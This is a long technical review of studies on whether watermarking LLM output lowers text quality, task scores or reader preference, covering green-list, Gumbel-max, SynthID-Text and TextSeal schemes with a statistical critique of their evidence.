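Falsehoods that sound natural don't raise perplexity. Kirchenbauer and colleagues print a pair of samples that continue an article about the Bee Gees. The unmarked text credits the band with a 1990 hit, "Don't Stop Believing", which is a 1981 song by Journey. The marked text credits them with a 1990 album that doesn't exist. Both texts have low perplexity, 3.15 for the unmarked one and a better 1.93 for the marked one.

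Lost style can go unnoticed too. The Dickens study prints a Gumbel-max rewrite of Scrooge's talk with the ghost and describes it as keeping the original tone and structure. But Scrooge's pun, "more of gravy than of grave", has become a remark about gristle and flesh, and the last sentence is ungrammatical. Yet the rewrite's perplexity is only 2.61. The study doesn't print an unmarked rewrite of the passage, so the small model may have caused these faults, rather than the watermark. The study's conclusion acknowledges that automatic measures can't capture everything a human reader would notice.

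Repetition lowers perplexity, because a model easily predicts a phrase it has just read. If the second half of a 200-token text copied the first half, with each copied token at 99%, a perplexity of 5 would drop to about 2.2. *WeaveMark* (2026) reports a mild version of this in its own tests, where an 8-billion-parameter model sometimes copied its own context, with or without a watermark. Zhao and colleagues measured repetition separately. These are their results for 500 news continuations by Qwen3-4B, scored by Qwen3-8B:

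| Scheme | Caught at 1% false alarms | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences | Similarity to human text (MAUVE, 1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 4.92 | 4% | 0.98 |
| Green list, weaker | 96.4% | 5.51 | 4% | 0.98 |
| Green list, stronger | 99.8% | 6.65 | 4% | 0.96 |
| Gumbel-max | 98.0% | 4.89 | 18% | 0.74 |
| SynthID-Text | 98.6% | 5.05 | 4% | 0.96 |

Gumbel-max has the best perplexity of any watermark in the table, slightly better than no watermark. But its text repeats more than four times as often as the others' and is the least like human writing. The same pattern appeared with Llama-2-7B and on question answering. Masking repeated windows or adding a second key should reduce the problem, but the table doesn't cover either.

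### Asking a model to judge

An automatic judge is a language model that compares two texts and picks the better one. *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* (Singh and Zou, 2023) reports a well-known early test. Llama-2-7B continued 1,003 openings of up to 50 words, taken from Wikipedia, news articles and scientific abstracts, once with a green-list watermark and once without. GPT-3.5-Turbo then scored each pair on seven criteria, such as coherence and depth of detail, and picked the better text. It picked the unmarked text in 67.4% of cases and the marked text in 25.5%, and rated the rest as ties. The marked texts lost most clearly on coherence.

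The watermark in this test was very strong, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 4. A δ of 4 multiplies a green token's odds by 55, compared with 7.4 at δ = 2. When the model gives a token 98% probability, the plain scheme would pick a different token about 17% of the time at these settings, compared with 4.5% at the usual γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. Singh and Zou also tried δ at 2 and 8. The judge's preference for unmarked text grew with δ, and at 2 it had trouble telling the texts apart. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence about a watermark at ordinary strength.

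Singh and Zou ran the same test on a distortion-free watermark, a relative of Gumbel-max that takes its random numbers from a fixed list of 256 entries. The result was almost identical, with 67.5% for the unmarked text and 25.3% for the marked. They conclude that even distortion-free schemes degrade text in practice. Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence against the claim that such watermarks leave the quality of single answers intact.

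The watermarking principle may not have caused the gap. All the marked texts were generated with one key, and so with the same list of random numbers, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The marked and unmarked texts also came from different programs, and the paper doesn't report the temperature or top-p of either. In the printed example, the distortion-free text finishes an advertisement for a plot of land and then continues into a profile of an Australian prime minister. The program seems to have failed to stop when the model had finished, which would hurt coherence. A simple classifier without the key also separated the distortion-free texts from unmarked ones far better than it separated the strongly marked green-list texts, which suggests some difference beyond the watermark. In a trial of TextSeal by Sander and colleagues, human raters showed almost no preference between marked and unmarked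 text.

### How far to trust the judges

Judges tend to favour a text for its position, as GPT-5.1 did in the STELA comparison. Singh and Zou randomised the order, which cancels the bias on average but leaves the noise. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini judge each pair twice with the positions swapped, and counts a win only when the verdicts agree. This is stricter, but wins can still occur by chance. A judge that ignored the content and picked the second text two thirds of the time would still produce a win in four pairs out of nine, split evenly between the two sides.

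Judges also disagree with one another. On 200 news samples, the GPT judges that Singh and Zou compared gave the same verdict 71% to 76.5% of the time. Two judges choosing independently at the overall verdict rates of 67%, 26% and 7% would agree about 52% of the time. A fourth judge, Llama-2-7B, agreed with the others only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

Changing a judge's prompt can reverse its verdict. Singh and Zou print GPT-3.5-Turbo's reasoning about the land advertisement under two prompts. It chose the unwatermarked text with the detailed prompt but the watermarked text with the simple one. The watermarked text is the one that offers the land as a homestead, a farm or a place to park an RV, although the caption labels it as unwatermarked.

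Judges also don't reliably check facts. In the same example, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both advertisements full marks for accuracy, with the explanation that neither needed fact-checking. One included driving directions that the model had no way of knowing. More than half of all pairs tied on accuracy. Singh and Zou read this as a sign that the watermark doesn't affect accuracy, but a judge that doesn't look for errors would also produce ties.

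More recent studies, with newer judges, mostly find little difference between watermarked and unmarked text. *MirrorMark* (2026) tests a distortion-free watermark that carries a message. GPT-4o scored 300-token texts for coherence, clarity, naturalness and overall quality, and the scores for watermarked and unmarked text were statistically indistinguishable, as the theory predicts for single answers.

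*Look It Up* (2026), which also hides a message in the text, had Mistral 7B Instruct write with and without the watermark. Gemma 4 31B then judged which of two texts seemed more authentic as social writing. It rated marked and unmarked text about equally, with a slight preference for the marked. Its reasons included a more conversational tone in some marked texts and "corporate" phrasing in some unmarked ones. A judge that attends to tone may miss errors that a careful reader would catch.

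*CoheMark* (2025), which presents a scheme that marks whole sentences, found that GPT-4o's preferences conflicted with traditional measures of quality, and cited this as a reason to rely more on judges. But the conflict alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. Determining that requires an outside standard, such as whether a program runs or whether a question with a known answer is answered correctly.

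## Does watermarking lower scores on tasks?

Automatic judges can prefer fluent but false text, so researchers have tested watermarked models on the benchmarks with answer keys that developers use to compare models. The green-list watermark lowers most scores, by about 1% to about 70%, depending mainly on the watermark's strength. In the tests so far, distortion-free watermarks leave the average score almost unchanged, though a single key can still lower the score on a particular benchmark by a few points.

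### Three watermarks at equal strength

The same δ makes a watermark easier to detect in some models than in others, so a fair comparison has to fix the detection rate first. Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023), in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, did this for three open models of about 7 billion parameters. For each model and watermarking scheme, they found settings at which the detector caught 75% of 50-token continuations of web text, with 1% false alarms. Several pairs of γ and δ reach that rate, and they kept the pair with the lowest perplexity. They called this strength moderate, and also tuned light (50% caught) and heavy (95%) versions. For LLaMA 7B, the moderate green-list settings were γ = 0.1 and δ = 2.13.

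The comparison covered the plain green list and two variants, EWD and SIR. EWD generates text in the same way but has a better detector, so it can use a smaller δ. SIR chooses the green list based on the meaning of the preceding text instead of its last token, which should help the watermark survive paraphrasing.

A model that guesses on yes/no questions still gets half of them right, so they measured how much of the score above guessing survives:

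normalised score = (marked − guessing) / (unmarked − guessing).

If a model scores 80% on yes/no questions without a watermark and 74% with one, its advantage over guessing, which would score 50%, falls from 30 points to 24. The normalised score is therefore 24/30, or 80%.

The table shows their full results, averaged over the three models. Classification covers sentiment, yes/no questions and a three-way test of whether one text supports another. The multiple-choice questions test common sense, the short-answer questions test reading comprehension, and the translations are from English into French and German.

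| Task type | Green list, moderate | EWD, moderate | SIR, moderate | Green list, heavy | SIR, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 88.6% | 92.1% | 70.8% | 86.1% | 49.9% |
| Multiple choice | 97.8% | 98.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 47.5% |
| Short answers | 93.2% | 95.0% | 85.2% | 87.0% | 38.2% |
| Translation | 95.5% | 97.0% | 90.7% | 86.8% | 43.0% |

The green-list figures for short answers exclude an odd result from the DROP reading test, where Mistral 7B scored 22 to 29% higher with the green list than without it. EWD lowered the model's score on the same test.

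Ajith and colleagues summarise the losses as 10 to 20% for classification, about 7% for multiple choice, 10 to 15% for short answers and 5 to 15% for translation. The average losses for the green list and EWD at moderate strength are mostly smaller. SIR accounts for much of the loss, and LLaMA 7B's scores usually fell more than Mistral 7B's.

### When the key always favours one label

The classification average combines keys that do no harm with keys that ruin the task. An application that sorts reviews or answers yes/no questions usually wraps every input in the same template, such as one ending in "Answer:". With a one-token window, the green list depends only on the key and the colon, so it is the same for every input. If "Yes" and "No" have the same colour, the boost doesn't change which one wins, but if "Yes" is green and "No" is red, "Yes" gets the boost every time.

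If only "Yes" is boosted, δ = 2.13 multiplies its odds by 8.4, so the model answers "Yes" unless it was at least 89% sure of "No". With γ = 0.1, the two labels land on different lists for 18% of keys. LLaMA 7B kept 91% of its usefulness on average on the yes/no benchmark BoolQ, so it must have lost about half of it under those keys and none under the rest.

Watermarking lowers scores more for weaker models. Ajith and colleagues found that, with 19% of keys, a moderate green-list watermark reduces OPT's accuracy on BoolQ to chance. On their three-way task, a key that boosts only "Neither" drives accuracy far below chance, because that label is correct for only 6% of test examples.

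The company that runs the model chooses one key, and the watermark's effect on a developer's labels depends on that key. The average effect across many keys is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any one application. A developer who noticed a problem could avoid it by changing the end of the prompt, which changes the list of tokens the watermark favors.

SIR does worst on these tasks partly because it makes about half of the vocabulary green, so two labels have a 50% chance of landing on different lists. If the boost is strong enough to decide every answer, half of all keys don't affect a two-label task and the other half reduce it to guessing. The average should then be 50%, which is exactly what all three models score under heavy SIR on BoolQ and the sentiment test. List size doesn't fully explain the low scores, though. When Ajith and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for the plain green list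 at the same detection rate, LLaMA 7B's average over all nine datasets fell only from 92% to 90%, while under SIR it was 79%.

SIR can also repeat its list from one input to the next, because prompts with the same instructions have similar meanings. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) takes a related approach for open-weight models. It builds a limited set of green lists into the model's last layer and selects among them by the meaning of the text. The paper reports minimal loss of capability compared with earlier methods, but a fixed prompt could well select the same list every time with this method also.

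Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because of how researchers score them. Software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest average probability per token, so the model doesn't write an answer. The options averaged 34 words in one dataset and 17 in the other. Over that many words, every option has a similar share of green tokens, so the boost shifts them all by similar amounts. It fits this explanation that the ranking of the options survived the watermark more often when the options were longer. Fernandez and colleagues had left such questions out of their tests, reasoning that a watermark acts only when the software samples text.

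Ajith and colleagues didn't test distortion-free watermarks, but a version of the label problem applies to them as well. Suppose a service uses single-key Gumbel-max at temperature 1, and its window of preceding tokens lies within the fixed end of the prompt. "Yes" then has the same keyed number r for every input, and "No" has the same number s. The rule picks "Yes" whenever the model gives it a probability above

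ln r / (ln r + ln s).

With r = 0.4 and s = 0.9, that cut-off is 90%, so the classifier answers "No" to almost everything. Across keys, the cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so on average the marked model makes as many mistakes as an unmarked one that samples at random. But under a single key the mistakes can all be in the same direction, whereas the unmarked model makes them in both. At temperature 0, Gumbel-max leaves no mark, so this effect disappears, but the green list still adds its bias.

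### Why other early tests found much more harm, or hardly any

Two other studies from 2023 seem to contradict each other. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *WaterBench*, tested four green-list variants on nine tasks and reported that scores fell by more than half. Fernandez and colleagues concluded that a watermark doesn't significantly affect performance. Most of the disagreement comes from strength, as the green-list results show:

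| Test | Share of marked texts caught | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues, δ = 1 | 2% of chat answers, at one false alarm in 100,000 | 1–7% |
| Ajith and colleagues, moderate | 75% of 50-token texts, at one in 100 | 2–11% |
| Tu and colleagues, lower strength | 71% of all answers, at z = 4 | 34% |
| Tu and colleagues, higher strength | 95% of all answers, at z = 4 | 62–72% |

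Two of the nine tasks that Tu and colleagues chose have reference answers averaging 3.0 and 1.6 tokens. A text of T tokens, all green, has a z-score of √(T(1 − γ)/γ), so with half the vocabulary green it takes 16 tokens to reach 4. To detect 90% of answers on such tasks, the researchers had to make the watermark extremely strong. They tuned each scheme once for all the tasks, so the long answers were marked just as strongly. This often produced bad prose. For example, when asked for actors who started on Broadway, the marked model began "There is a very successful list actors who started in Broadway".

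On open-ended instructions, GPT-4 preferred the unwatermarked Llama 2 chat model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 54.7% of the time. With the green-list watermark at the higher strength, that rate fell to 0.6%, a loss of quality too large for a commercial product.

The lower-strength results are more useful because they separate short answers from long ones. The detector identified none of the watermarked answers to the short factual questions and all of those to the long-form questions. The score on the long-form questions fell by only 8.7%, but that score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. On the open-ended instructions, at the same settings, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers fell from 54.7% to 19.0%, so ROUGE-L may miss much of the loss in quality.

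Ajith and colleagues criticise Tu and colleagues for choosing arbitrarily among the pairs of γ and δ that give the same detection rate. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one pair for each watermark strength. A better pair could have lowered quality less, but probably not enough to make a 95% detection rate workable on three-token answers.

Fernandez and colleagues tested LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters with a green-list boost of only δ = 1, always choosing the top-scoring token. The watermark could therefore change a choice only when a green-list token already scored fairly close to the top. The average score over six benchmarks of mathematics, code and factual questions fell from 20.5% to 19.1% for the smallest model and from 32.6% to 32.2% for the largest.

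They took this to mean that more capable models are less affected. Ajith and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared LLaMA 7B with larger and newer models in the same family, though the differences were small and, with the plain green list, both reading tests showed the opposite. The factual questions in the Fernandez test don't show a clear trend either. With a one-token window, the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell by 2.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.1 for the 13-billion model and 1.9 for the 30-billion model. Much of the apparent improvement with size comes from HumanEval, where one problem is worth 0.6 points and the watermarked 30-billion model happened to score higher than the unwatermarked one.

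The same tests included Gumbel-max, and its scores were almost identical to the unmarked ones. The match is too close to be good evidence that the watermark doesn't lower scores. The 7-billion-parameter model solved exactly 12.80% of HumanEval both without a watermark and with Gumbel-max at each of seven window lengths. Random sampling would have given different programs and different pass rates. The model must have chosen nearly the same tokens every time, which leaves hardly any room for a watermark.

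### Wrong facts in fluent text

Fernandez and colleagues and Ajith and colleagues warn that watermarks can introduce factual errors that perplexity doesn't capture. Ajith and colleagues give examples from translation. In one, an English headline says that a member of parliament has asked the minister Brigitte Grouwels to resign. LLaMA 7B translates it correctly without a watermark, but with a moderate green-list watermark, its French translation says that the minister herself asked to be relieved of her duties. In another, Mistral 7B with SIR turns "a must for our nation" into something that "we really miss".

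In a third example, the English sentence says that a man faces 10 counts of murder and 16 of attempted murder. OPT's marked German version says that he has been convicted of them, a serious error in a news report. But its unmarked version also gets the charges wrong, turning the attempted murders into murders. In a fourth example, the unmarked model gives 2011 as the release year of a series due in 2021. Ajith and colleagues don't count the errors on each side, so these few examples show that the marked models make such mistakes but not how many of them the watermark caused.

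The fall on Natural Questions gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The watermarked models lost between 6% and 13% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, with a watermark so weak that the detector almost never found it in chat answers. As with the trivia questions that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, the losses were mostly on questions where the model leaned towards the right answer without being sure, so a weak boost was enough to change the answer.

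### Diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in no fixed order. The green-list scheme needs some adaptation for these models because a token's left-hand neighbour may still be blank when the model picks the token.

*DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compares such an adapted green list with a new method that marks the meaning of short passages. At each step, the software tries several ways of filling a few blanks, drafts the rest of the passage for each, and keeps the attempt whose meaning scores highest under the key. On the model LLaDA1.5-8B, average benchmark accuracy was 70.55% without a watermark, 68.92% with the new method and 62.97% with the green list. The new method took an average of 0.64 seconds per token, compared with 0.12 for the green list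 and 0.05 without a watermark. Ma and colleagues were testing a rival's method against their own, so the six-point gap in accuracy may overstate their method's advantage.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which introduced the adapted green list, reports milder and less regular effects. It tested two other diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, at a temperature of 0.1. Losses varied greatly between benchmarks, with no clear pattern across models or watermark settings. The largest were on MMLU (general knowledge), MBPP (code) and GSM8K (mathematics). Standard MMLU questions ask for a single letter after a fixed phrase, so a key that favours one letter could explain some of the irregularity there. The code and mathematics losses fit the earlier finding that green-list watermarks do the most harm where one wrong token spoils the answer.

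### A distortion-free watermark on twelve benchmarks

The largest recent test of a distortion-free scheme comes from Sander and colleagues, the developers of TextSeal. They ran Qwen 3.5-27B on twelve benchmarks with its reasoning switched on and a limit of 3,000 reasoning tokens. They used two temperatures, of which the higher gives the stronger watermark. These are the percentages of correct answers:

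| Benchmarks | Temperature 0.6, unmarked | Temperature 0.6, marked | Temperature 1, unmarked | Temperature 1, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (three) | 71.7 | 72.3 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 97.0 | 93.3 | 98.2 | 94.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 50.2 | 49.2 | 49.3 | 48.5 |
| Knowledge (three) | 38.5 | 39.2 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
| Common sense (four) | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| All twelve | 70.6 | 70.6 | 69.3 | 69.1 |

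The overall averages with and without watermarking are as close as the theory predicts, but the code scores differ by more. Sander and colleagues describe a slight drop of one to two points on code. The drop on HumanEval is 3.7 points at both temperatures, or six of its 164 problems, and the average drop over the two code benchmarks is more than two points.

They found the same fault in every program that failed only with the watermark. The model had used a type annotation such as `List[...]` without importing `List`, so the program crashed. They reasonably call this a formatting omission and not a failure of reasoning. The function would work in a file that already imported `List` but would cause an error in an empty one.

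A fixed key could produce a repeated fault of this kind. Many answers to coding problems open with the same few tokens, and the model must then either begin with the imports or go straight to the function. With one key, the keyed numbers at that point are the same in every answer. If they tilt the choice towards going straight to the function, the model will leave out the imports in many programs, just as a fixed prompt can push a classifier towards one label.

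Sander and colleagues then repeated five of the benchmarks with five random seeds for the unmarked model and five keys for the marked one. The average scores without and with the watermark were close: 97.1% and 97.6% on HumanEval, 41.0% and 40.6% on AIME, 95.9% and 95.6% on GSM8K, 50.2% and 49.8% on MBPP, and 87.6% and 87.1% on MMLU. So the watermark doesn't lower code scores in general. However, HumanEval scores varied much more between keys (a standard deviation of 2.4 points) than between seeds (0.9 points) unless the software masked repeated windows.

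If a company deploys the watermark with a bad key, its model could therefore score several points lower on some kind of task until the company changes the key. The company can easily guard against this by running its benchmarks under several candidate keys and discarding the poor ones.

The MMLU scores cast some doubt on the main table. In that table, the model scored about 50% with or without the watermark, but it scored about 87% in the repeated runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a mistake in how the software extracted the answers. The comparison between marked and unmarked answers should still be valid despite such a mistake, but it would be noisier.

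The benchmarks also include SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the model mostly gets wrong. At the lower temperature, it answered 16.0% correctly with the watermark and 15.8% without it. At the higher temperature, the scores were 13.7% with the watermark and 15.5% without it. Neither difference is clear evidence that the watermark lowered accuracy.

### Longer reasoning, refusals and long tasks

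Task scores don't measure other changes in a model's behavior, such as how often it refuses to answer. Sander and colleagues had another model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, answer 6,000 everyday questions in five languages, with and without TextSeal, which they applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The watermarked model refused 0.7% of the questions and the unmarked one 0.6%. In 21 cases only the watermarked model refused, and in 15 only the unmarked one did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The watermarked model answered in the wrong script 1.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the unmarked one. Because these were harmless questions, the test provides little evidence about whether a watermark changes how a model responds to dangerous requests.

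The reasoning was longer with the watermark, averaging 240 tokens against 207 without it. It was longer in all five languages, by 64 tokens in Arabic and Hindi and by 14 in Japanese. Sander and colleagues think this is probably sampling variance, but the gap seems too large for that. They capped the reasoning at 2,000 tokens. Even if every answer had used either no reasoning or all 2,000 tokens, the widest possible spread, a gap of 33 tokens over 6,000 questions would be nearly three standard errors. A more likely cause is their use of a single key throughout, which can push all reasoning that starts with the same words in the same direction. Repeated phrases that make the model loop could also contribute. Longer reasoning takes more time and money, even when the answers are as good.

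Some evidence about longer reasoning comes from the mathematics solutions, up to 8,192 tokens long, in which single-key Gumbel-max often looped. TextSeal's two keys largely fixed the looping, and 47.0% of its solutions passed the filter, compared with 48.0% of the unmarked ones. In the ReasonMark tests, the green list lowered a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score by only about one point.

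None of these experiments tested long tasks with many steps, where small losses add up. If a task takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99.5% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in 61% of attempts. At 99.4% per step, that falls to 55%. A loss of a tenth of a point per step is too small to detect with a benchmark whose average moves by half a point between runs, so a watermarked model could closely match an unwatermarked one on twelve short tests and still do noticeably worse on long ones.

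A green-list watermark is likely to lower task scores. A distortion-free scheme shouldn't lower the success rate of a single step, averaged over keys, but the steps of one task share a key and many short phrases. An agent that retries after a failure may start with the same few words, and the watermark then makes it more likely to repeat the mistake, unless the error has changed the model's probabilities.

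## Can readers tell, and which text do they prefer?

Explanations and stories can't be graded against an answer key, so researchers have also asked people to compare watermarked and unwatermarked text. Readers preferred the unwatermarked text when the green-list boost was strong. Studies of distortion-free watermarks have found no clear preference, and the largest set of side-by-side comparisons suggests that any preference is small, at least for short answers to everyday questions. None of these experiments asked readers to identify the watermarked text, so readers who showed no preference may still have noticed a difference.

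### Strong green-list watermarks

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, had the open chat model Vicuna answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", once without a watermark and once with a green-list watermark at γ = 0.25 and δ = 4. Nine computer-science graduate students picked the better answer in each pair. They could look up facts and spend up to five minutes on a pair, but ties weren't allowed. They chose the unmarked answer in 109 of 177 ratings, or 61.6%.

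The students preferred the unmarked answer in 61.6% of pairs. If they had guessed every time, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 400 tries. The 95% interval runs from roughly 54% to 69%, and the real uncertainty is somewhat larger because nine people supplied all the ratings. The same 61.6% would result if the unmarked answer was visibly better in 23% of pairs and the students guessed at the rest. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the majority weak and the watermark very strong. In Singh and Zou's test, which used the same γ and δ, GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the unmarked text in 73% of the pairs that it didn't call a tie.

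Kirchenbauer and colleagues showed the students only pairs in which both answers were longer than 200 tokens, their lengths differed by at most 50 tokens, and the marked answer had a z-score above 4. That left 205 of 2,758 questions. The z-score rule selects for text the watermark altered heavily, which could make the preference look larger than it would be across all the questions. The length rules could make it look smaller, because they remove answers that the watermark cut short or caused to ramble.

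Tu and colleagues ran a human test at far stronger settings to check whether people agreed with GPT-4's verdicts. Three annotators with university degrees compared answers to everyday instructions with those of text-davinci-003, the older OpenAI model that GPT-4 had also used as a baseline. They cast 1,500 votes on 100 answers from each of five models: Llama 2 without a watermark, and Llama 2 with each of four green-list variants, tuned so that the detector caught 70% of all marked answers. The annotators preferred the unmarked model's answers in 50.3% of votes. They preferred the marked answers about as rarely as GPT-4, which had chosen them 4% to 19% of the time.

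The settings explain most of this collapse. Three of the variants used a δ of 12.5 or 15, and the fourth banned red tokens outright. A δ of 12.5 multiplies a green token's odds by about 270,000, so these were effectively bans, and they covered between 25% and 35% of the vocabulary at each step. Readers can notice damage on that scale without a key. Tu and colleagues print samples from an even stronger setting, where some marked answers repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit and others use hyphens or asterisks where the model would normally put bullet points.

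Neither experiment tested readers on text at δ = 2, the common setting. Readers noticed a heavy green-list watermark, but their preference could be much smaller at ordinary strength.

### Thumbs up and down in Gemini

Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on users of Google's Gemini chatbot. The service sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

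Dathathri and colleagues define the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates as shares of all the thumbs that users gave. Under this definition the two shares add up to 100%, so one should rise by exactly as much as the other falls. The published changes are not equal, but they would be consistent as relative changes if users press thumbs-up about twice as often as thumbs-down. Either way, the difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text is tiny.

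The trial's precision depends on the number of votes, but its description gives only the number of responses. If users voted on one response in a hundred, each version would have received about 100,000 votes, and chance alone could move the thumbs-up share by up to 0.4 percentage points in either direction. If they voted on one in a thousand, chance could move it by up to 1.3 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a loss of several points, but a gap of 0.01% doesn't show that the true effect is that small.

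A comparison of thumbs-up rates could easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the watermark spoiled one answer in 1,000, and everyone who voted on a spoiled answer pressed thumbs-down instead of thumbs-up. The thumbs-up share would fall by 0.1 percentage points, too little to detect even with 200,000 votes.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes would miss many faults. A user who asks when a bridge opened usually doesn't know the answer, so a fluent sentence with the wrong year can earn a thumbs-up. Few people would press thumbs-down because a sentence was slightly flat, which is close to Gruber's complaint that readers let sloppy prose pass. If duller answers led fewer people to vote, both counts would fall together and the shares would stay the same.

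The trial's strength is its realism, since the answers came from a commercial model and users had asked for them because they needed them. A watermark that regularly produced garbled or unhelpful text would very probably have changed the ratings.

### Why "no significant difference" is a weak result

Dathathri and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison and published the ratings. Raters read side by side the watermarked and unwatermarked answers that the open model Gemma 7B-IT gave to 3,000 "Explain Like I'm Five" questions. They judged each pair on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. They showed no significant preference for either version on any of the five, whether or not the analysis included ties.

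A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. A small study rarely produces surprising data, so it rarely finds a difference. Suppose 20 readers each compare a marked text with an unmarked one, and 12 prefer the unmarked text while 8 prefer the marked one. Fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the result is not significant. But the data are also compatible with 80% of all readers preferring the unmarked text.

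Larger studies can also miss a preference if it is small. Suppose raters preferred one text in 1,500 of 3,000 pairs and had no preference in the rest, and that readers in general would favour the unmarked text by 52% to 48%. A study of that size would miss the preference about two times in three.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, which starts by assuming no difference, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as a chosen margin. The researcher sets this margin beforehand as the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then needs enough evidence to reject the assumption. One method uses two one-sided tests, which check separately whether marked text could be better or worse by more than the margin. In practice, the researcher checks whether the 90% interval for the difference fits inside the margin on both sides. A study that is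 too small has a wide interval and fails the equivalence test, but its researchers could still report "no significant difference" from an ordinary test.

### Six thousand pairs in five languages

Sander and colleagues ran an equivalence test on TextSeal, using the same 6,000 pairs of GPT-OSS answers in which they had counted refusals. Of these pairs, 2,000 were in English and 1,000 in each of the four other languages. The model was told to write 50 to 150 words of plain prose. Three annotators, all native speakers with postgraduate education and at least two years' experience, judged each pair without knowing which answer was watermarked. They could prefer either answer or call both equally good or equally bad.

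Each pair's result was the majority vote. Sander and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when all three annotators chose different options. The last column gives the percentage of pairs won by the watermarked answer minus the percentage won by the unwatermarked one, with its 90% interval.

| Language | Marked preferred | Unmarked preferred | Both good | Both bad | No majority | Marked minus unmarked (points) |
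|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 124 | 146 | 1,482 | 92 | 156 | −1.1 (−2.5 to +0.3) |
| Arabic | 201 | 181 | 168 | 287 | 163 | +2.0 (−1.2 to +5.2) |
| Chinese | 84 | 74 | 514 | 272 | 56 | +1.0 (−1.1 to +3.1) |
| Hindi | 91 | 89 | 435 | 278 | 107 | +0.2 (−2.0 to +2.4) |
| Japanese | 143 | 130 | 275 | 228 | 224 | +1.3 (−1.4 to +4.0) |
| All | 643 | 620 | 2,874 | 1,157 | 706 | +0.4 (−0.6 to +1.4) |

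Annotators rated 79% of the pairs as ties. In the rest, they preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unwatermarked one 620 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test established equivalence within a margin of 5 points, both overall and in every language except Arabic.

The Arabic result narrowly failed the test (p = 0.062, where passing required less than 0.05), but it gives no reason to worry about quality. Its interval crosses the margin only at the top, at +5.2, where the marked answers would be better than the unmarked ones. The lower end, which shows how much worse the marked answers could plausibly be, is −1.2, closer to zero than the lower end for English. English is the only language where annotators preferred the unmarked answer more often, by 146 to 124, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.20).

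### How much a five-point margin allows

The 5-point margin that Sander and colleagues use is looser than it sounds, because they measure it over all pairs and most pairs were ties. Annotators picked a winner in 1,263 of the 6,000. If the unmarked answer had led by 5% of all pairs, it would have won about 782 to 481, or 62% to 38%. Computer-science students split almost exactly that way on a green-list watermark at δ = 4. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the students couldn't call a tie, but many writers would care about a 62-to-38 preference.

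The overall interval stops at −0.6 points, well within the margin, so among annotators who picked a side, the true preference for unmarked text is unlikely to exceed about 51.4%. The interval for English alone still allows a 59% preference for the unmarked answer, although annotators picked a winner in only about one English pair in seven.

Much smaller differences are impractical to detect with this kind of study. To detect a 51% to 49% preference four times out of five, a study would need about 19,600 pairs in which readers pick a winner. If ties were as common as they were here, it would have to collect about 93,000 pairs in total.

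The ties are less conclusive than their number suggests. Sander and colleagues treat them as direct evidence that annotators couldn't tell the answers apart. But a tie can also mean that both answers were bad, as annotators decided for over a quarter of the Arabic, Chinese and Hindi pairs. If a model already writes poorly, a small extra loss of quality is hard to notice. In the 706 pairs without a majority, the three annotators all chose different options. Only two of the four options are ties, so at least one annotator preferred one of the answers.

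Majority voting also hides flaws that only some people notice. Suppose each of the three annotators independently has a 10% chance of spotting a real flaw in the watermarked answer and otherwise votes "both good". At least two of them will spot it in only 2.8% of pairs, and the rest will count as ties.

Annotators also often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict in 54% of English pairs but only 17% of Japanese ones. Any two Japanese annotators agreed 37% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen randomly among the four options. Random votes favour neither text, so they tend to hide a real difference. Showing the same annotators some text with a known fault, such as a strong green-list watermark, would test whether they notice differences, but the TextSeal study did not do this.

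All the watermarked answers also used a single key, so the intervals in the table account for variation between questions but not between keys. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, scores varied more from key to key than chance would explain, and reader preferences could too.

### Anthropic's internal tests

Anthropic cites the Google studies in its August 2026 explanation of Claude's watermark and says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's writing. The explanation omits the results, the number of texts and readers, and whether people or software did the judging. The company's help page on marking says the watermark doesn't change the meaning, quality or readability of a response, but it has no test data either. Without a sample size or a margin, outsiders can't tell whether the tests could have detected a small effect.

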